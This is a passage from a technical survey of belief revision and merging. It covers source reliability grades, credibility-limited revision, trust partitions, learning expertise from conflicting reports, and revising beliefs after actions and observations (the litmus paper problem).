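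Delgrande and colleagues knew of no earlier work on iterated revision that had considered prioritised monotonicity. This condition rules out some well-known operators, even when the latest reports are the most reliable. One is restrained revision. In the previous section's example of the strange animal, an agent that uses this operator and starts with no opinion hears "red" and then "not both red and a bird", and believes that the animal is red. If it had heard "bird" first, it would end up believing that the animal is not red. The oldest report, which counts as the least reliable here, would have removed a belief that the two more reliable reports support. Natural revision fails in the same way, but lexicographic revision does not.

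AGM revision is the two-grade case of this scheme, in which the old beliefs are one report and the new information is a more reliable one. The basic merging postulates then yield R1 to R4. R5 and R6 follow from one further postulate about adding a report to the top grade.

The weakness of prioritised monotonicity is its strictness. Suppose a barcode scan puts the table in office 1 and ten visitors independently report seeing it elsewhere at that moment. If the scan has a higher grade than the visitors, the manager must believe the scan, even if the number of visitors rises to a hundred. Delgrande and colleagues concede that priorities could work in a less radical way. They suggest a softer postulate, under which enough repetitions of a report can overcome a contrary report one grade higher, but leave it for later research.

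Ranking functions can represent both policies by giving each report a strength and making a world's rank depend on the total strength of the reports that are false in it. If the scan has strength 3 and each visitor has strength 1, four visitors outweigh the scan. If every report is stronger than all the reports of lower grades put together, the visitors cannot outweigh the scan however many there are, and the result is the same as leximin.

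### What the merging postulates imply about C1 to C4

Delgrande and colleagues reinterpret Darwiche and Pearl's postulates by assigning one report to each reliability grade and reading "A and then B" as "A, and a more reliable report B". They prove that C1, C3, C4 and the independence postulate follow from the merging postulates.

C1 concerns a report B that implies A. Merging A and B gives B, because B includes everything in A. By right associativity, the agent can replace the pair with B before merging the less reliable reports, so A makes no difference.

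The argument for independence takes three steps:

1. Let B be the most reliable report and A the next. Suppose that without A, the agent would not reject A after merging B with the rest.
2. The agent always believes the most reliable report, so those merged beliefs include B. A and B must therefore be consistent with each other.
3. By optimism, merging A and B alone makes the agent believe both. By prioritised monotonicity, the weaker reports cannot remove either belief, so the agent believes A.

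C3 and C4 follow from independence, so justifying them does not require assuming that newer reports are better. An agent that ranks its reports by reliability has the same reasons to accept both postulates.

C2 does not follow from the other postulates. In this setting, it requires the agent to ignore completely any report that conflicts with a more reliable one. Suppose the less reliable report is "*a* and *b*" and the more reliable one is ¬*a*. An operator based on Dalal's distance satisfies the other postulates and concludes that *a* is false and *b* is true, but C2 would require the agent to forget *b*.

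For bases with one report per grade, linear merging is the only operator that satisfies C2 as well as consistency, optimism, prioritised monotonicity and right associativity. Right associativity lets the agent take the reports one at a time, starting with the most reliable. The agent must then follow linear merging, because optimism requires it to add each report that is consistent with its beliefs so far, and C2 requires it to discard completely any report that is not.

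If a single report says that the adder and the multiplier are working, and a more reliable report says that the adder is not, linear merging and discrimin both drop the whole first report. If the two claims are separate reports in the same grade, discrimin keeps the belief about the multiplier. Whether the claims come in one report or two matters only when there is a conflict. Chandler and Booth explain that an agent that has just accepted two reports together should have the same beliefs as one that has accepted a single report combining them. The two agents' beliefs may differ once a later report contradicts one of the parts.

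Schwind and Konieczny found something similar for operators that merge equally reliable reports and follow a large enough majority. All of these operators satisfy counterparts of C1 and independence, but only one satisfies the counterpart of C2. That operator ranks worlds by how many reports are false in them, and it counts a nearly true report the same as any other false report.

### Where the grades come from

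The obvious objection is that merging by reliability requires someone to grade the sources, while trusting the newest report requires only knowing when each report arrived. Liberatore (2021), in *Merging with unknown reliability*, shows why it is a mistake to give all sources the same grade when nothing is known about their reliability.

Two sources score three scenarios from 0 (most likely) to 3 (least likely). The agent adds the scores for each scenario and believes the one with the lowest total.

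| Scenario | Source 1 | Source 2 | Total if the sources count equally | Total if source 1 counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An agent that assumes its sources are equally reliable believes B. If it then learns that source 1 is twice as reliable as source 2, it can no longer choose between B and C. Its beliefs become less definite even though it has only gained information, because it had no grounds for the assumption that led it to B.

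Liberatore proposes that the agent consider every possible weighting of the sources and accept only what holds under all of them. Each of the three scenarios comes out best under some weighting, so the agent begins with no opinion. If it then learns that source 1 counts double, it can rule out A, so the new information narrows the possibilities as it should.

The choice between discrimin and leximin can depend on what the agent knows about its sources. Liberatore proves that, when each report counts as either true or false in a world, considering every weighting leads to the same beliefs as discrimin with all the reports in one grade. If one source reports *p* and two deny it, the first might be more reliable than both of the others, so an agent that doesn't know how reliable they are should stay neutral about *p*. Following the majority, as leximin does, makes sense if the agent knows that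 the three sources are equally reliable.

Neutrality is safe but not very useful, so it would help to learn the grades. Liberatore (2018), in *Belief revision by examples*, infers them from an earlier conflict whose correct answer is now known. For example, one long-range sensor on an unmanned vehicle identifies a distant object as a wall, and another identifies it as a fence. When the vehicle gets closer, its vision system establishes that the object is a fence. The next time the two sensors disagree, the vehicle can trust the one that was right.

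More generally, the agent looks for grades that would have produced the correct answer. Suppose the first source reports *a*, the second reports "*b* but not *a*", and the second report turns out to be exactly right. Merging the reports gives this answer if the second source has the higher grade, so the agent gives it that grade. If the second source later reports "*b* but not *c*" while the first reports "*a* and *c*", the agent believes "*b* but not *c*".

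Sometimes many different grades fit what the agent learns. Suppose three sources report A, B and C, of which only B and C conflict, and the agent learns that A is true and that either B or C is true. If B and C have the same grade, discrimin gives this answer whether A's grade is higher than theirs, equal to it or lower, so the agent has learned nothing about how A's source compares with the others.

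In other cases, no assignment of grades fits what the agent learns. Suppose four sources report A, B, C and D, and the only reports that can be true together are the pairs A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and A. The agent then learns that either A and B are true or C and D are. To keep both of these correct pairs and exclude the other two, the top grade cannot contain both B and C, or both D and A, so it must contain just A and C, or just B and D. If it contains A and C, then B and D must share a grade, because otherwise one of the correct pairs would lose. But then the pair B and C does as well as the correct pairs, and discrimin cannot exclude it. Liberatore proves that this problem never arises with three reports or fewer.

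When no grades fit, Liberatore suggests trying a different merging operator or splitting a source by topic, since a computer scientist may know about algorithms but not about the way to a restaurant. If both sources denied something that turns out to be true, no grades could have given the right answer, and the agent should distrust both. Checking whether suitable grades exist can also be slow, because the problem is coNP-complete even for a fixed number of reports, so no known method is fast in every case. The more serious limitation is that the vehicle grades its sensors on a single disagreement, in which the sensor that was right may just have been lucky.

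### Grading sources by their own reports

*Belief Merging by Source Reliability Assessment* (Liberatore, 2016) proposes a method for an agent that has no correct answers to learn from. The agent guesses which sources are reliable and merges the reports accordingly. It then counts a source as reliable if each of its reports is consistent with the merged result. If the sources counted as reliable differ from those it guessed, the agent rejects the guess.

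Suppose source A reports "*x* and *y*", source B reports "*x*", and source C reports "*x* but not *y*". If the agent guesses that only A is reliable, merging gives *x* and *y*. But B's report is consistent with this result, so B should have counted as reliable too, and the guess fails the test. The two guesses that pass are that A and B are reliable and that B and C are reliable. Both give *x*, but they disagree about *y*, so the agent can believe *x* but has no opinion about *y*.

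The agent could have reached the same conclusion by applying discrimin with all three reports in one grade. Liberatore proves that the two conclusions always match if each source makes one report and the agent sorts sources only into reliable and unreliable. A single report contains no evidence about its source beyond the report itself.

The method can achieve more when sources make several reports. Suppose source 1 reports *x*, source 2 reports both "*y*" and "*y* but not *x*", and source 3 reports "*x* but not *y*". With all the reports in one grade, discrimin leaves three possibilities: both *x* and *y* are true, only *x* is, or only *y* is. Suppose the agent guesses that only source 1 is reliable. Merging could then give "*x* and *y*", which fits the guess, or "*x* but not *y*", which conflicts with it because source 3 would also be reliable. A stricter version of the test rejects a guess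 if any result conflicts with it. Rejecting this guess eliminates "*x* and *y*", so the agent concludes that exactly one of *x* and *y* is true.

If the agent uses the finer grades of always right, partly right and always wrong, some sets of sources have no grading that passes the stricter test. The agent could instead grade sources by the percentage of their reports that fit the result, but Liberatore points out that any cut-off is arbitrary. There is no obvious reason to call a source reliable at 90% and not at 89%.

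The method also depends on false reports contradicting something. From November 2005 to September 2006, Wikipedia had an article about Porchesia, an invented Mediterranean island supposedly home to 300,000 people. Liberatore mentions the hoax to show how hard it is to check large amounts of information from unknown sources. Wikipedia's article on the Mediterranean did not mention the island, which was suspicious but did not contradict the hoax. A program that tests only for consistency would find no conflict unless somebody added a sentence such as "the article on the Mediterranean names every large island".

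Liberatore expects the method to be most useful when at least one source is known to be fully reliable. The agent then considers only gradings that put this source at the top, and any source that contradicts it cannot count as fully reliable. But someone has to identify the fully reliable source by other means.

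## The view that a report should be judged before it is believed

Some reports deserve doubt because of their content, and some sources know one subject well and another badly. An agent that chooses between conflicting reports by reliability grade alone ignores both facts. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, several websites announced that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump. Bonanno (2019), in *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision*, points out that many readers dismissed the story as fake news. The success postulate would require them to believe it.

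In *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations*, Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern give the example of a robot with a noisy sensor. The robot may have strong reasons to think its latest observation is wrong, but under the postulate it would still have to believe that observation.

### A set of credible reports

Credibility-limited revision, which Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues proposed in 2001, adds a test before revision. The agent has a set C of credible sentences, which are the ones it is prepared to accept. If K • A is the result of receiving report A, then

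- K • A = K ∘ A, if A is in C
- K • A = K, if A is not in C.

*On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (Sauerwald, Kern-Isberner and Beierle, 2021) lists six postulates that Richard Booth and colleagues gave for this operation in 2012. As before, Bel(E) is what an agent believes in epistemic state E.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| CL1 | Bel(E • A) ⊨ A, or Bel(E • A) ≡ Bel(E) | The agent either believes the report or keeps exactly its old beliefs. |
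| CL2 | If Bel(E) ∧ A is consistent, then Bel(E • A) ≡ Bel(E) ∧ A | If the report fits the old beliefs, the agent adds it. |
| CL3 | Bel(E • A) is consistent | The agent's beliefs are always consistent. |
| CL4 | If A ≡ B, then Bel(E • A) ≡ Bel(E • B) | Wording makes no difference. |
| CL5 | If Bel(E • A) ⊨ A and A ⊨ B, then Bel(E • B) ⊨ B | If the agent would accept a report, it would also accept anything that follows from it. |
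| CL6 | Bel(E • (A ∨ B)) is equivalent to Bel(E • A), to Bel(E • B), or to Bel(E • A) ∨ Bel(E • B) | The response to "A or B" is the response to A, the response to B, or what the two have in common. |

The agent has a set of credible worlds, which includes its belief state, and ranks only those worlds by plausibility. It accepts a report only if the report is true in at least one credible world, and then moves to the most plausible credible worlds where the report is true. Suppose the manager believes the table is in office 1 but also finds office 2 and the storage room credible. He ignores a report that the table is on the roof. If he hears that it is on the roof or in storage, he accepts the report and concludes that the table is in storage.

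Under CL2, the credible set protects the beliefs an agent already has, but the agent can still pick up new ones from anybody. If the manager has no opinion about where the lamp is and a stranger says that it is in the canteen, he must believe the stranger.

### Reports that only raise a doubt

An agent may also take a report seriously without believing it. In Bonanno's example, a detective has three suspects, Ann, Bob and Carla, and has ruled out Ann because of her impeccable past. New evidence then points to Ann. The detective's belief state is {Bob, Carla}, and there are three possible responses:

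| Status of the report "Ann did it" | New belief state |
|---|---|
| credible | {Ann} |
| allowable | {Ann, Bob, Carla} |
| rejected | {Bob, Carla} |

If the report is allowable, the detective pools the old belief state with the one that ordinary revision would produce, and so stops believing that Ann is innocent but does not come to believe that she is guilty. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2023) uses the same rule with two levels of credibility and one of incredibility.

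Bonanno's version also avoids the problem with CL2. An allowable report that fits the agent's beliefs changes nothing, so if the stranger's reports are merely allowable, the manager can still have no opinion about the lamp. For the same reason, however, allowable reports have no cumulative effect. The first makes the detective undecided about Ann, and ten more leave the detective undecided.

### Reports that need an explanation

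Booth and Varzinczak (2026) criticize CL5 in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*. They imagine someone who hears "my five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today" and does not believe it. The same person might well believe that the king visited a local school today and had lunch there with the nephew. CL5 rules this out because the longer story implies the shorter one. Booth and Varzinczak replace CL5 with the weaker requirement that if A and B are both credible, so is "A or B".

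Their method gives each world two numbers instead of one rank. In an interval order the first number is never larger than the second, and together they mark a range of plausibility, so the agent need not rank two worlds whose ranges overlap. A biorder also allows the first number to be the larger, which marks a world that the agent cannot accept as it stands. When a report arrives, the agent does the following:

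1. Among the worlds where the report is true, it finds the smallest second number.
2. It keeps those worlds whose first number is no larger than that.
3. If no world is left, it ignores the report and keeps its old beliefs.

The following numbers reproduce the story about the king.

| World | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| no lunch, no school visit | 0 | 0 |
| no lunch, school visit | 0 | 0 |
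| lunch, no school visit | 2 | 1 |
| lunch, school visit | 2 | 2 |

For the report "lunch", the smallest second number is 1. Both lunch worlds have 2 as their first number, so neither is kept and the agent ignores the report. For "lunch and a school visit", only the last world is relevant. Its two numbers are equal, so the agent accepts the report.

In 2025 Nicolas Schwind had already proposed a condition to replace CL5, but Booth and Varzinczak find it too rigid. Under his condition, if adding a detail makes a credible story incredible, no further detail can make it credible again. Their counterexample is Bob's claim that he had lunch with the prime minister, which becomes credible once we hear that the prime minister was visiting Bob's institute. If Bob adds that they also had dinner together, the story becomes incredible again, but it could regain credibility if he then added that they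 had discussed dinner plans over lunch.

The biorder method handles such stories only when they arrive as a single report. It assigns an order to each set of beliefs but does not relate the order before a report to the order after it. It therefore cannot guarantee that an agent who is told about the school visit, and an hour later about the lunch, will believe both. Booth and Varzinczak leave sequences of reports to later work.

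Ranges of plausibility can make an agent give up a belief even when every report is credible and consistent with it. Suppose an agent believes that if the alarm rang, the guard logged it, and then learns that the guard logged nothing. Ordinary revision adds this and concludes that the alarm was silent. But if the range for "silent, not logged" is 0 to 3 and the range for "rang, not logged" is 2 to 3, the agent keeps both worlds and so no longer believes that the guard would have logged an alarm. Designers can prevent this by requiring every world in the belief state to rank strictly above every world outside it.

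### Disbelieved reports that still count

Boutilier and colleagues do not use a set of credible sentences. They distinguish a sentence's being true from the agent's observing it, and they give the agent two sets of numbers:

- a ranking function over the worlds
- for each world and each possible report, a number for how surprising it would be to receive that report in that world.

After a report, the agent changes the rank of each world *w* as follows:

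new rank of *w* = old rank of *w* + surprise of the report in *w* − *m*,

where *m* is the smallest value of "old rank + surprise" in any world. Subtracting *m* keeps the most plausible worlds at 0. This is the counterpart of Bayes' rule in probability theory, with addition in place of multiplication.

Suppose the manager is fairly sure that the table is in office 1, so office 2 has rank 3. The caretaker, who is usually right, checks several times on the same day. A correct report from the caretaker has surprise 0 and a wrong one has surprise 2.

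| Report | Surprise if the table is in office 1 | Surprise if it is in office 2 | New rank of office 1 | New rank of office 2 | The manager believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | 0 | 3 | office 1 |
| "office 2" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | office 1 |
| "office 2" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | office 2 |
| "office 1" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | office 1 |

After the first report, the sums are 0 + 2 = 2 for office 1 and 3 + 0 = 3 for office 2. Subtracting 2 gives 0 and 1. The manager disbelieves the caretaker but is now less sure, so a second report is enough to change his mind. The three reports would give the same final ranks in any order.

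So far this gives the same results as adding up the strengths of the reports that are false in each world. But separate numbers for each world also allow a report to be evidence for something other than what it states. Boutilier and colleagues imagine a market researcher who sends the same person several questionnaires asking for their salary to the nearest $10,000. The researcher starts out thinking that the salary is $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000 and that people usually exaggerate. Some overstate their salary by $20,000 every time, while others start $10,000 too high and add another $10,000 with each questionnaire.

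If the first answer is $60,000, the salary is probably $40,000 or $50,000, depending on what type of exaggerator the respondent is. If the second answer is $70,000, the researcher concludes that the figure is rising and that the salary is $50,000. The researcher believes neither answer, and the respondent has never mentioned $50,000.

To reason about such patterns, the researcher has to rank whole sequences of answers for every possible salary. The calculation for the table is much simpler because it uses the Markov assumption, under which how surprising a report is depends only on the world, not on earlier reports. That is reasonable if the caretaker looks again each time. If he misread a door number on his first visit and is repeating himself from memory, the second report is not new evidence, and the manager should not have changed his mind.

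Boutilier and colleagues also ask when repeated reports lead an agent towards the truth. Repeated reports can lead the agent away from it even if, in every world, a true report is less surprising than a false one. Suppose people who earn $100,000 or more rarely answer a question about their income, while people who earn $90,000 sometimes round up. The answer "$100,000 or more" might then have surprise 3 if the person earns that much and surprise 2 if not. After *n* such answers, the total surprise is 3*n* in the first case and 2*n* in the second, so each further answer makes it less plausible that the person earns $100,000 or more.

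If receiving a report is less surprising in every world where it is true than in any world where it is false, two weak forms of the success postulate follow. First, one report is enough to convince an agent that did not already believe the opposite. Second, an agent that did believe the opposite will come to believe the report after enough repetitions, unless its earlier observations have ruled it out. The full postulate holds only if false reports are impossible.

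### Trust by topic

In credibility-limited revision, the agent accepts or refuses each report as a whole, although many reports are partly right. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* illustrates this with a robot ordered to move a cup to a table and fill it. The agent does not know whether the cup is broken. If it is, the robot can move it but cannot fill it. Ordinary update may produce a state in which the broken cup is on the table and full. One credibility-limited method eliminates the possibility that the cup was broken, and another leaves the broken cup where it was. The selective method weakens the order separately for each starting world, so a broken cup ends up on the table but empty.

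Hunter (2014) weakens reports according to who makes them in *Belief Revision and Trust*. In Hunter's example, a patient with trouble breathing visits a doctor while wearing a necklace. The doctor says that the patient has a throat infection and that the diamond in the necklace is fake. The patient has good reason to believe the diagnosis but little reason to believe the claim about the diamond.

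Hunter represents trust by a partition, which divides the worlds into groups called cells. The patient trusts the doctor to tell apart worlds in different cells, but not worlds in the same cell. Here the doctor's partition has two cells:

- sick with a real diamond, and sick with a fake one
- well with a real diamond, and well with a fake one.

When the doctor makes a report, the patient finds every cell that contains a world where the report is true, then revises by the statement that the actual world is in one of those cells. The report "sick, and the diamond is fake" is true in only one world, but that world shares a cell with the world where the patient is sick and the diamond is real. The patient therefore revises only by "sick".

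Suppose the patient starts out believing that they are well and their diamond is real, and ranks other worlds by how many basic sentences would have to change truth value. The table compares the doctor with a jeweller the patient trusts only about diamonds.

| Report | Belief if the doctor says it | Belief if the jeweller says it |
|---|---|---|
| "You are sick" | sick, real diamond | well, real diamond |
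| "The diamond is fake" | well, real diamond | well, fake diamond |
| "You are sick and the diamond is fake" | sick, real diamond | well, fake diamond |

Hunter states the doctor's results for an order in which all worlds outside the belief state are tied. With that order, a patient who learned of the illness would stop believing that the diamond is real, so the example needs an order like the one used here.

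If all the worlds are in one cell, the patient ignores everything the source says, even when it fits the patient's beliefs. A source with no relevant expertise therefore cannot fill in the gaps in an agent's beliefs, although CL2 would allow this. If every world has its own cell, the result is ordinary revision. Partitions can also express finer distinctions than a list of subjects. As Hunter notes, a doctor may be an expert on lung infections in factory workers but not in the crew of a space shuttle.

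Booth and Hunter (2018) showed in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision* that blurring can reward dishonesty. Suppose a patient has disease 1 but finds disease 2 more plausible. The patient trusts a doctor to tell disease 3 from the other two, but not to tell disease 1 from disease 2. If the doctor says "disease 1", the patient takes this to mean "disease 1 or 2" and concludes that it is disease 2. If the treatment for disease 3 also works for disease 1 and the treatment for disease 2 is harmful, the doctor would do better to say, falsely, "disease 3".

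### Degrees of trust

Partitions do not help when two sources contradict each other on a subject where the agent trusts both, because no world fits both reports. Hunter's graded version replaces the partition with a distance between worlds, which measures how strongly the agent trusts a source to tell two worlds apart. In Hunter's example, a general practitioner and a specialist examine a patient for an ear infection and for skin cancer.

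| Source | Distance between worlds that differ only on skin cancer | Distance between worlds that differ on the ear infection |
|---|---|---|
| General practitioner | 1 | 2 |
| Specialist | 2 | 2 |

The agent puts two worlds in the same cell if they are no further apart than some threshold. It starts the threshold at 0, where both doctors can tell all the worlds apart, and raises it until the blurred reports are consistent with each other.

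Suppose the general practitioner says there is no skin cancer and the specialist says there is. At threshold 0 the reports conflict. At threshold 1 the general practitioner can no longer distinguish worlds that differ only on skin cancer, so that report becomes empty. The specialist's report is unaffected, so the patient believes the specialist. If the two disagree about the ear infection instead, the conflict lasts until threshold 2, where both reports become empty and the patient keeps the old belief.

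The single threshold can discard undisputed claims when a report covers several subjects. Suppose the specialist says "skin cancer, but no ear infection" and the general practitioner says "ear infection". The dispute over the ear infection sets the threshold to 2, which also removes the diagnosis of skin cancer, although nobody disputed it. Best-out merging has the same problem.

The method also needs a stronger condition on distances than Hunter gives. If worlds 1 and 2 are 1 apart, worlds 2 and 3 are 1 apart, and worlds 1 and 3 are 2 apart, the cells at threshold 1 overlap. They therefore do not form a partition. The distances for the two doctors avoid this problem.

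### Learning who the experts are

Hunter's agent has to know in advance what each source is good at. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Who's the Expert?*, describe an agent that works this out from the reports while forming its beliefs about the facts. They use two ideas from *A Logic of Expertise* (Singleton 2021). A source has expertise on a sentence if it could tell in every possible world whether the sentence is true. A report is sound if it is true once we ignore whatever lies outside the source's expertise.

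In Singleton's example, an economist says that widespread vaccination will help the economy recover and that the vaccine can cause health problems. If the first claim is true and the second false, the report as a whole is false. It is still sound, because the economist is an expert on the economy and not on health.

Singleton and Booth assume that every report is sound, so sources are honest and make mistakes only outside their expertise. They also assume that a source's expertise is the same in every case. One source is completely reliable, such as a laboratory test or the agent's own observation. Their main example has two patients, two doctors and four reports:

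1. A blood test shows that patient 1 has condition X.
2. Dr A says that patient 2 has X.
3. Dr B says that patient 2 does not have X.
4. Dr A says that patient 1 does not have X.

The agent can infer that at least one of the doctors lacks expertise on X, because reports 2 and 3 contradict each other. The test shows that report 4 is false, and experts are never wrong, so Dr A has no expertise on X. Expertise does not vary between patients, so the agent should also give no weight to Dr A's report about patient 2, even though the test was on a different patient.

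All this counts as knowledge, which the agent will never have to give up if the assumptions are right. The agent still does not know whether patient 2 has X, because Dr B may not be an expert either. To decide, it needs a default, for example that sources are experts unless the reports show otherwise. It then believes Dr B and concludes that patient 2 does not have X. The order of the four reports makes no difference.

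The conclusions can depend on how the agent measures expertise. Suppose a test shows that a patient has X, and a doctor says that the patient has Y but not X. The doctor is wrong about X, but should the agent believe the part about Y? Singleton and Booth compare two methods:

- One method maximises the number of basic sentences on which sources are experts. It treats the doctor as an expert on Y and accepts that part of the report.
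- The other maximises the number of cells in the sources' partitions. It leaves Y open, because the doctor may instead have mistaken a patient with only X for one with only Y. That error merges just two worlds, the same number as an error about X alone.

### Who sets the credible set

The postulates for credibility-limited revision do not determine which reports are credible. Sauerwald and colleagues state that for any set of sentences that includes the agent's beliefs and meets two conditions, some credibility-limited operator accepts exactly the reports in that set. The set must contain everything that follows from each of its members, and whenever it contains "A or B", it must contain at least one of A and B. A gullible agent and a very stubborn one can therefore both satisfy CL1 to CL6.

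The designer has to choose which worlds the agent can accept, and the agent may never recover from a bad choice. Sauerwald and colleagues describe one kind of agent whose acceptable worlds are the same in every epistemic state. If the actual world is not among them, no series of reports will lead the agent to it. They also consider agents whose acceptable worlds change. For example, an agent that believes Karl the camel has one hump or two may accept a report that he has two, and then refuse to believe that he has none.

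The ranking method of Boutilier and colleagues gives a better answer because it derives credibility from other numbers and lets it change with the evidence. The manager did not believe the caretaker's first report, that the table was in office 2, because that location had rank 3 and a mistake by the caretaker had surprise 2. The report lowered office 2 to rank 1, so the same report was now credible. Someone still has to supply the 3 and the 2. But unlike a list of credible sentences, these numbers can be checked against past records, because they estimate how often tables move and how often caretakers make mistakes.

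### Whether expertise can be learned without a trusted source

Contradictions can be enough to show that a source is not an expert. If two doctors disagree about the same patient, at least one of them lacks expertise, and so does a doctor who contradicts himself about a patient. In Singleton and Booth's model, however, reports can never prove that a source is an expert, even when a trusted source is available. Any set of reports is compatible with the ordinary sources being unable to tell any worlds apart and giving correct answers by luck. The agent's trust in a source is therefore a default unless it knew of the source's expertise beforehand.

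Without a trusted source, the default determines which reports the agent believes. Suppose Dr A says that patient 1 has X and Dr B denies it. Dr A also says that patient 2 has X, and there are no tests. One of Singleton and Booth's methods adds a penalty for each report that a source makes without expertise. Treating Dr A as the expert incurs one penalty, for Dr B's report, while treating Dr B as the expert incurs two. The agent therefore believes Dr A about both patients, only because Dr A has made more reports. Under this method, a doctor can win a dispute by making many reports about patients nobody else has seen.

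To justify letting the evidence affect the ranking in this way, Singleton and Booth prove a limit on operators with a fixed plausibility order. Such an operator cannot always accept an uncontradicted report if it also treats all ordinary sources alike, prefers worlds with more expertise and meets some basic postulates. Their scoring method can, but in doing so it counts an unchecked report as a sign of expertise.

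Truth discovery, a field of data research, addresses the same problem on a larger scale. According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015), its methods combine conflicting data by estimating each source's reliability, and have been applied successfully in many areas. Such estimates need some asymmetry between the sources. If two equally large groups of doctors contradict each other about every patient, swapping the groups' names leaves the evidence unchanged, so a method that treats sources alike has no basis for preferring either group. If one group is larger, the method can follow the majority, but that helps only if the majority is usually right.

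A single blood test is enough to break the tie. Hunter (2024) uses observations this way, with operators that change an agent's trust and beliefs together when a series of reports ends in an observation. The methods differ on how much one test should count. In Singleton and Booth's model, experts never make mistakes, so a doctor loses all expertise on X after one wrong diagnosis, even if the previous ninety-nine were correct. With the ranking method, the agent would assign the mistake a degree of surprise and keep learning from the doctor's reports.

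## How to combine known changes with later observations

The doctors in those examples report on patients whose condition stays the same. A robot carrying out a task has a harder job, because it changes the world and then observes the result. Hunter and Delgrande (2011), in *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, note that several formal languages for describing actions handle this by updating the agent's beliefs after each action and revising them after each observation. They argue that this procedure can lead an agent to beliefs that its own actions have made impossible.

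In their setting, the agent knows which actions it has performed and what each one does in every world. To account for an action, it replaces each world in its belief state with whatever the action turns that world into. Lang identified this calculation with update.

### When taking turns works

Robert Moore devised the litmus paper problem in 1985. A beaker contains either an acid or a base, and an agent dips white litmus paper into it. The paper turns red in an acid and blue in a base.

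1. Before dipping, the belief state is {white paper and acid, white paper and base}.
2. After dipping but before looking, it is {red paper and acid, blue paper and base}.
3. The agent sees that the paper is red, so it strikes out the second world and believes that the beaker contains an acid.

The agent first works out which worlds the action could have led to, then keeps those compatible with what it observes. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call this process filtering. It gives the right answer here because the observation fits one of the worlds the agent expected.

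Update alone cannot do this, for the same reason that it could not determine who had been in the office when Bob left. In *Generalized Update*, Boutilier (1995) points out that an agent updating by "the paper is blue" must find a successor in which the paper is blue for the acid world too.

### The extended litmus paper problem

Hunter and Delgrande add the possibility that the paper is ordinary white paper, which keeps its colour when dipped. The agent is sure it is holding litmus paper and does not know what is in the beaker. It dips the paper and sees that it is still white.

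| Stage | Worlds |
|---|---|
| Beliefs before dipping | white litmus and acid; white litmus and base |
| Beliefs after dipping, before looking | red litmus and acid; blue litmus and base |
| Worlds where the paper is white | white litmus and acid; white litmus and base; plain white and acid; plain white and base |
| A possible result of revising after the update | white litmus and acid; white litmus and base |
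| The result that Hunter and Delgrande want | plain white and acid; plain white and base |

The observation contradicts both worlds the agent expected, so revision must select other worlds. Dalal's operator is one of those that give the bad result in the fourth row, because going from "red litmus and acid" to "white litmus and acid" changes one basic sentence, while going to plain white paper changes at least two. The agent ends up believing that it dipped litmus paper into an acid or a base and that the paper stayed white, which cannot happen.

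Some AGM operators would instead conclude that the paper is plain. Hunter and Delgrande object that they would do so by luck, since the AGM postulates don't specify what dipping does. The observation gives the agent information about the start of the experiment, namely that the paper was never litmus paper.

If the agent adds the integrity constraint "litmus paper that has been dipped is not white", Dalal's operator gives the right answer. But the agent would have to work out new constraints of this kind after every action, and it could also lose what it knew about the alternatives. Suppose it knew from the start that plain paper comes only in practice kits, which nearly always contain a base. If it then sees white paper, it should conclude that the beaker contains a base, but Dalal's operator still leaves the contents undetermined.

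### Five conditions on the result

Hunter and Delgrande propose five properties for any method that handles a series of actions followed by an observation. Four sets of worlds are enough to state them:

- X contains the worlds that the agent expects after acting, given its starting beliefs.
- R contains the worlds that its actions could have led to from any starting world at all.
- O contains the worlds where the observation is true.
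- F is the agent's final belief state.

∩ denotes the set of worlds that two sets share, and ⊆ means that every world in the first set is also in the second.

| Property | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | If R ∩ O is not empty, F ⊆ O | The agent believes the observation if its actions could have led there from some starting world. |
| P2 | If R ∩ O is empty, F = X | If its actions could not have led there from anywhere, the agent ignores the observation. |
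| P3 | X ∩ O ⊆ F | The agent keeps every expected world that fits the observation. |
| P4 | If X ∩ O is not empty, F ⊆ X ∩ O | If some expected world fits the observation, the agent keeps only worlds of that kind. |
| P5 | F ⊆ R | The agent considers possible only what its actions could have produced. |

P3 and P4 cover the original litmus problem, where filtering is enough. In the extended problem, X ∩ O is empty, so we rely on P1 and P5, which together confine the final beliefs to R ∩ O. That set contains only the two worlds with plain white paper. The bad result violates P5.

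The properties do not determine which of those two worlds the agent should keep or how it should change its starting beliefs, although P5 often requires it to change them. P2 limits the success postulate. It is reasonable only if no action ever fails and nobody else interferes, and Hunter and Delgrande assume both.

### Belief evolution

Their own method, belief evolution, treats every observation as evidence about the starting state:

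1. For each observation, the agent finds the starting worlds from which its actions up to that point lead to a world where the observation is true.
2. It revises its starting beliefs by the set of worlds that pass this test for every observation.
3. It projects the result forward through its actions, one at a time.

Let K be the starting beliefs and Tᵢ the set that the agent finds in step 1 for observation *i*. Then

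K₀ = K ∘ (T₁ ∩ T₂ ∩ … ∩ Tₙ), and Kᵢ = Kᵢ₋₁ ⋄ action *i*.

The extended litmus problem has one action and one observation. Only plain white paper is white after dipping, so T₁ is {plain white and acid, plain white and base}. Each of these worlds differs on one basic sentence from the starting world with the same liquid, so Dalal's operator keeps both. Dipping does not change plain paper, so the agent ends up believing that the paper is plain and having no opinion about whether the beaker holds acid or base. The same operator gave the absurd answer before, but it does better here because the agent uses it to revise its beliefs about the moment before the dip.

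Belief evolution produces the whole series K₀, K₁, …, Kₙ, which is the agent's present account of what happened, not a record of what it believed at the time. After the experiment, the agent believes that it never held litmus paper, and the series doesn't show that it once thought otherwise.

### Updating the whole plausibility order

Taking turns goes wrong because the agent updates only its belief state. When an observation contradicts everything it expected, it needs its second and third choices, and it ranked those before it acted. Hunter and Delgrande prove that, for a single observation, belief evolution amounts to carrying the whole plausibility order through the actions and then revising in the usual way. If the order has numbered ranks, with 0 the most plausible, the rule is

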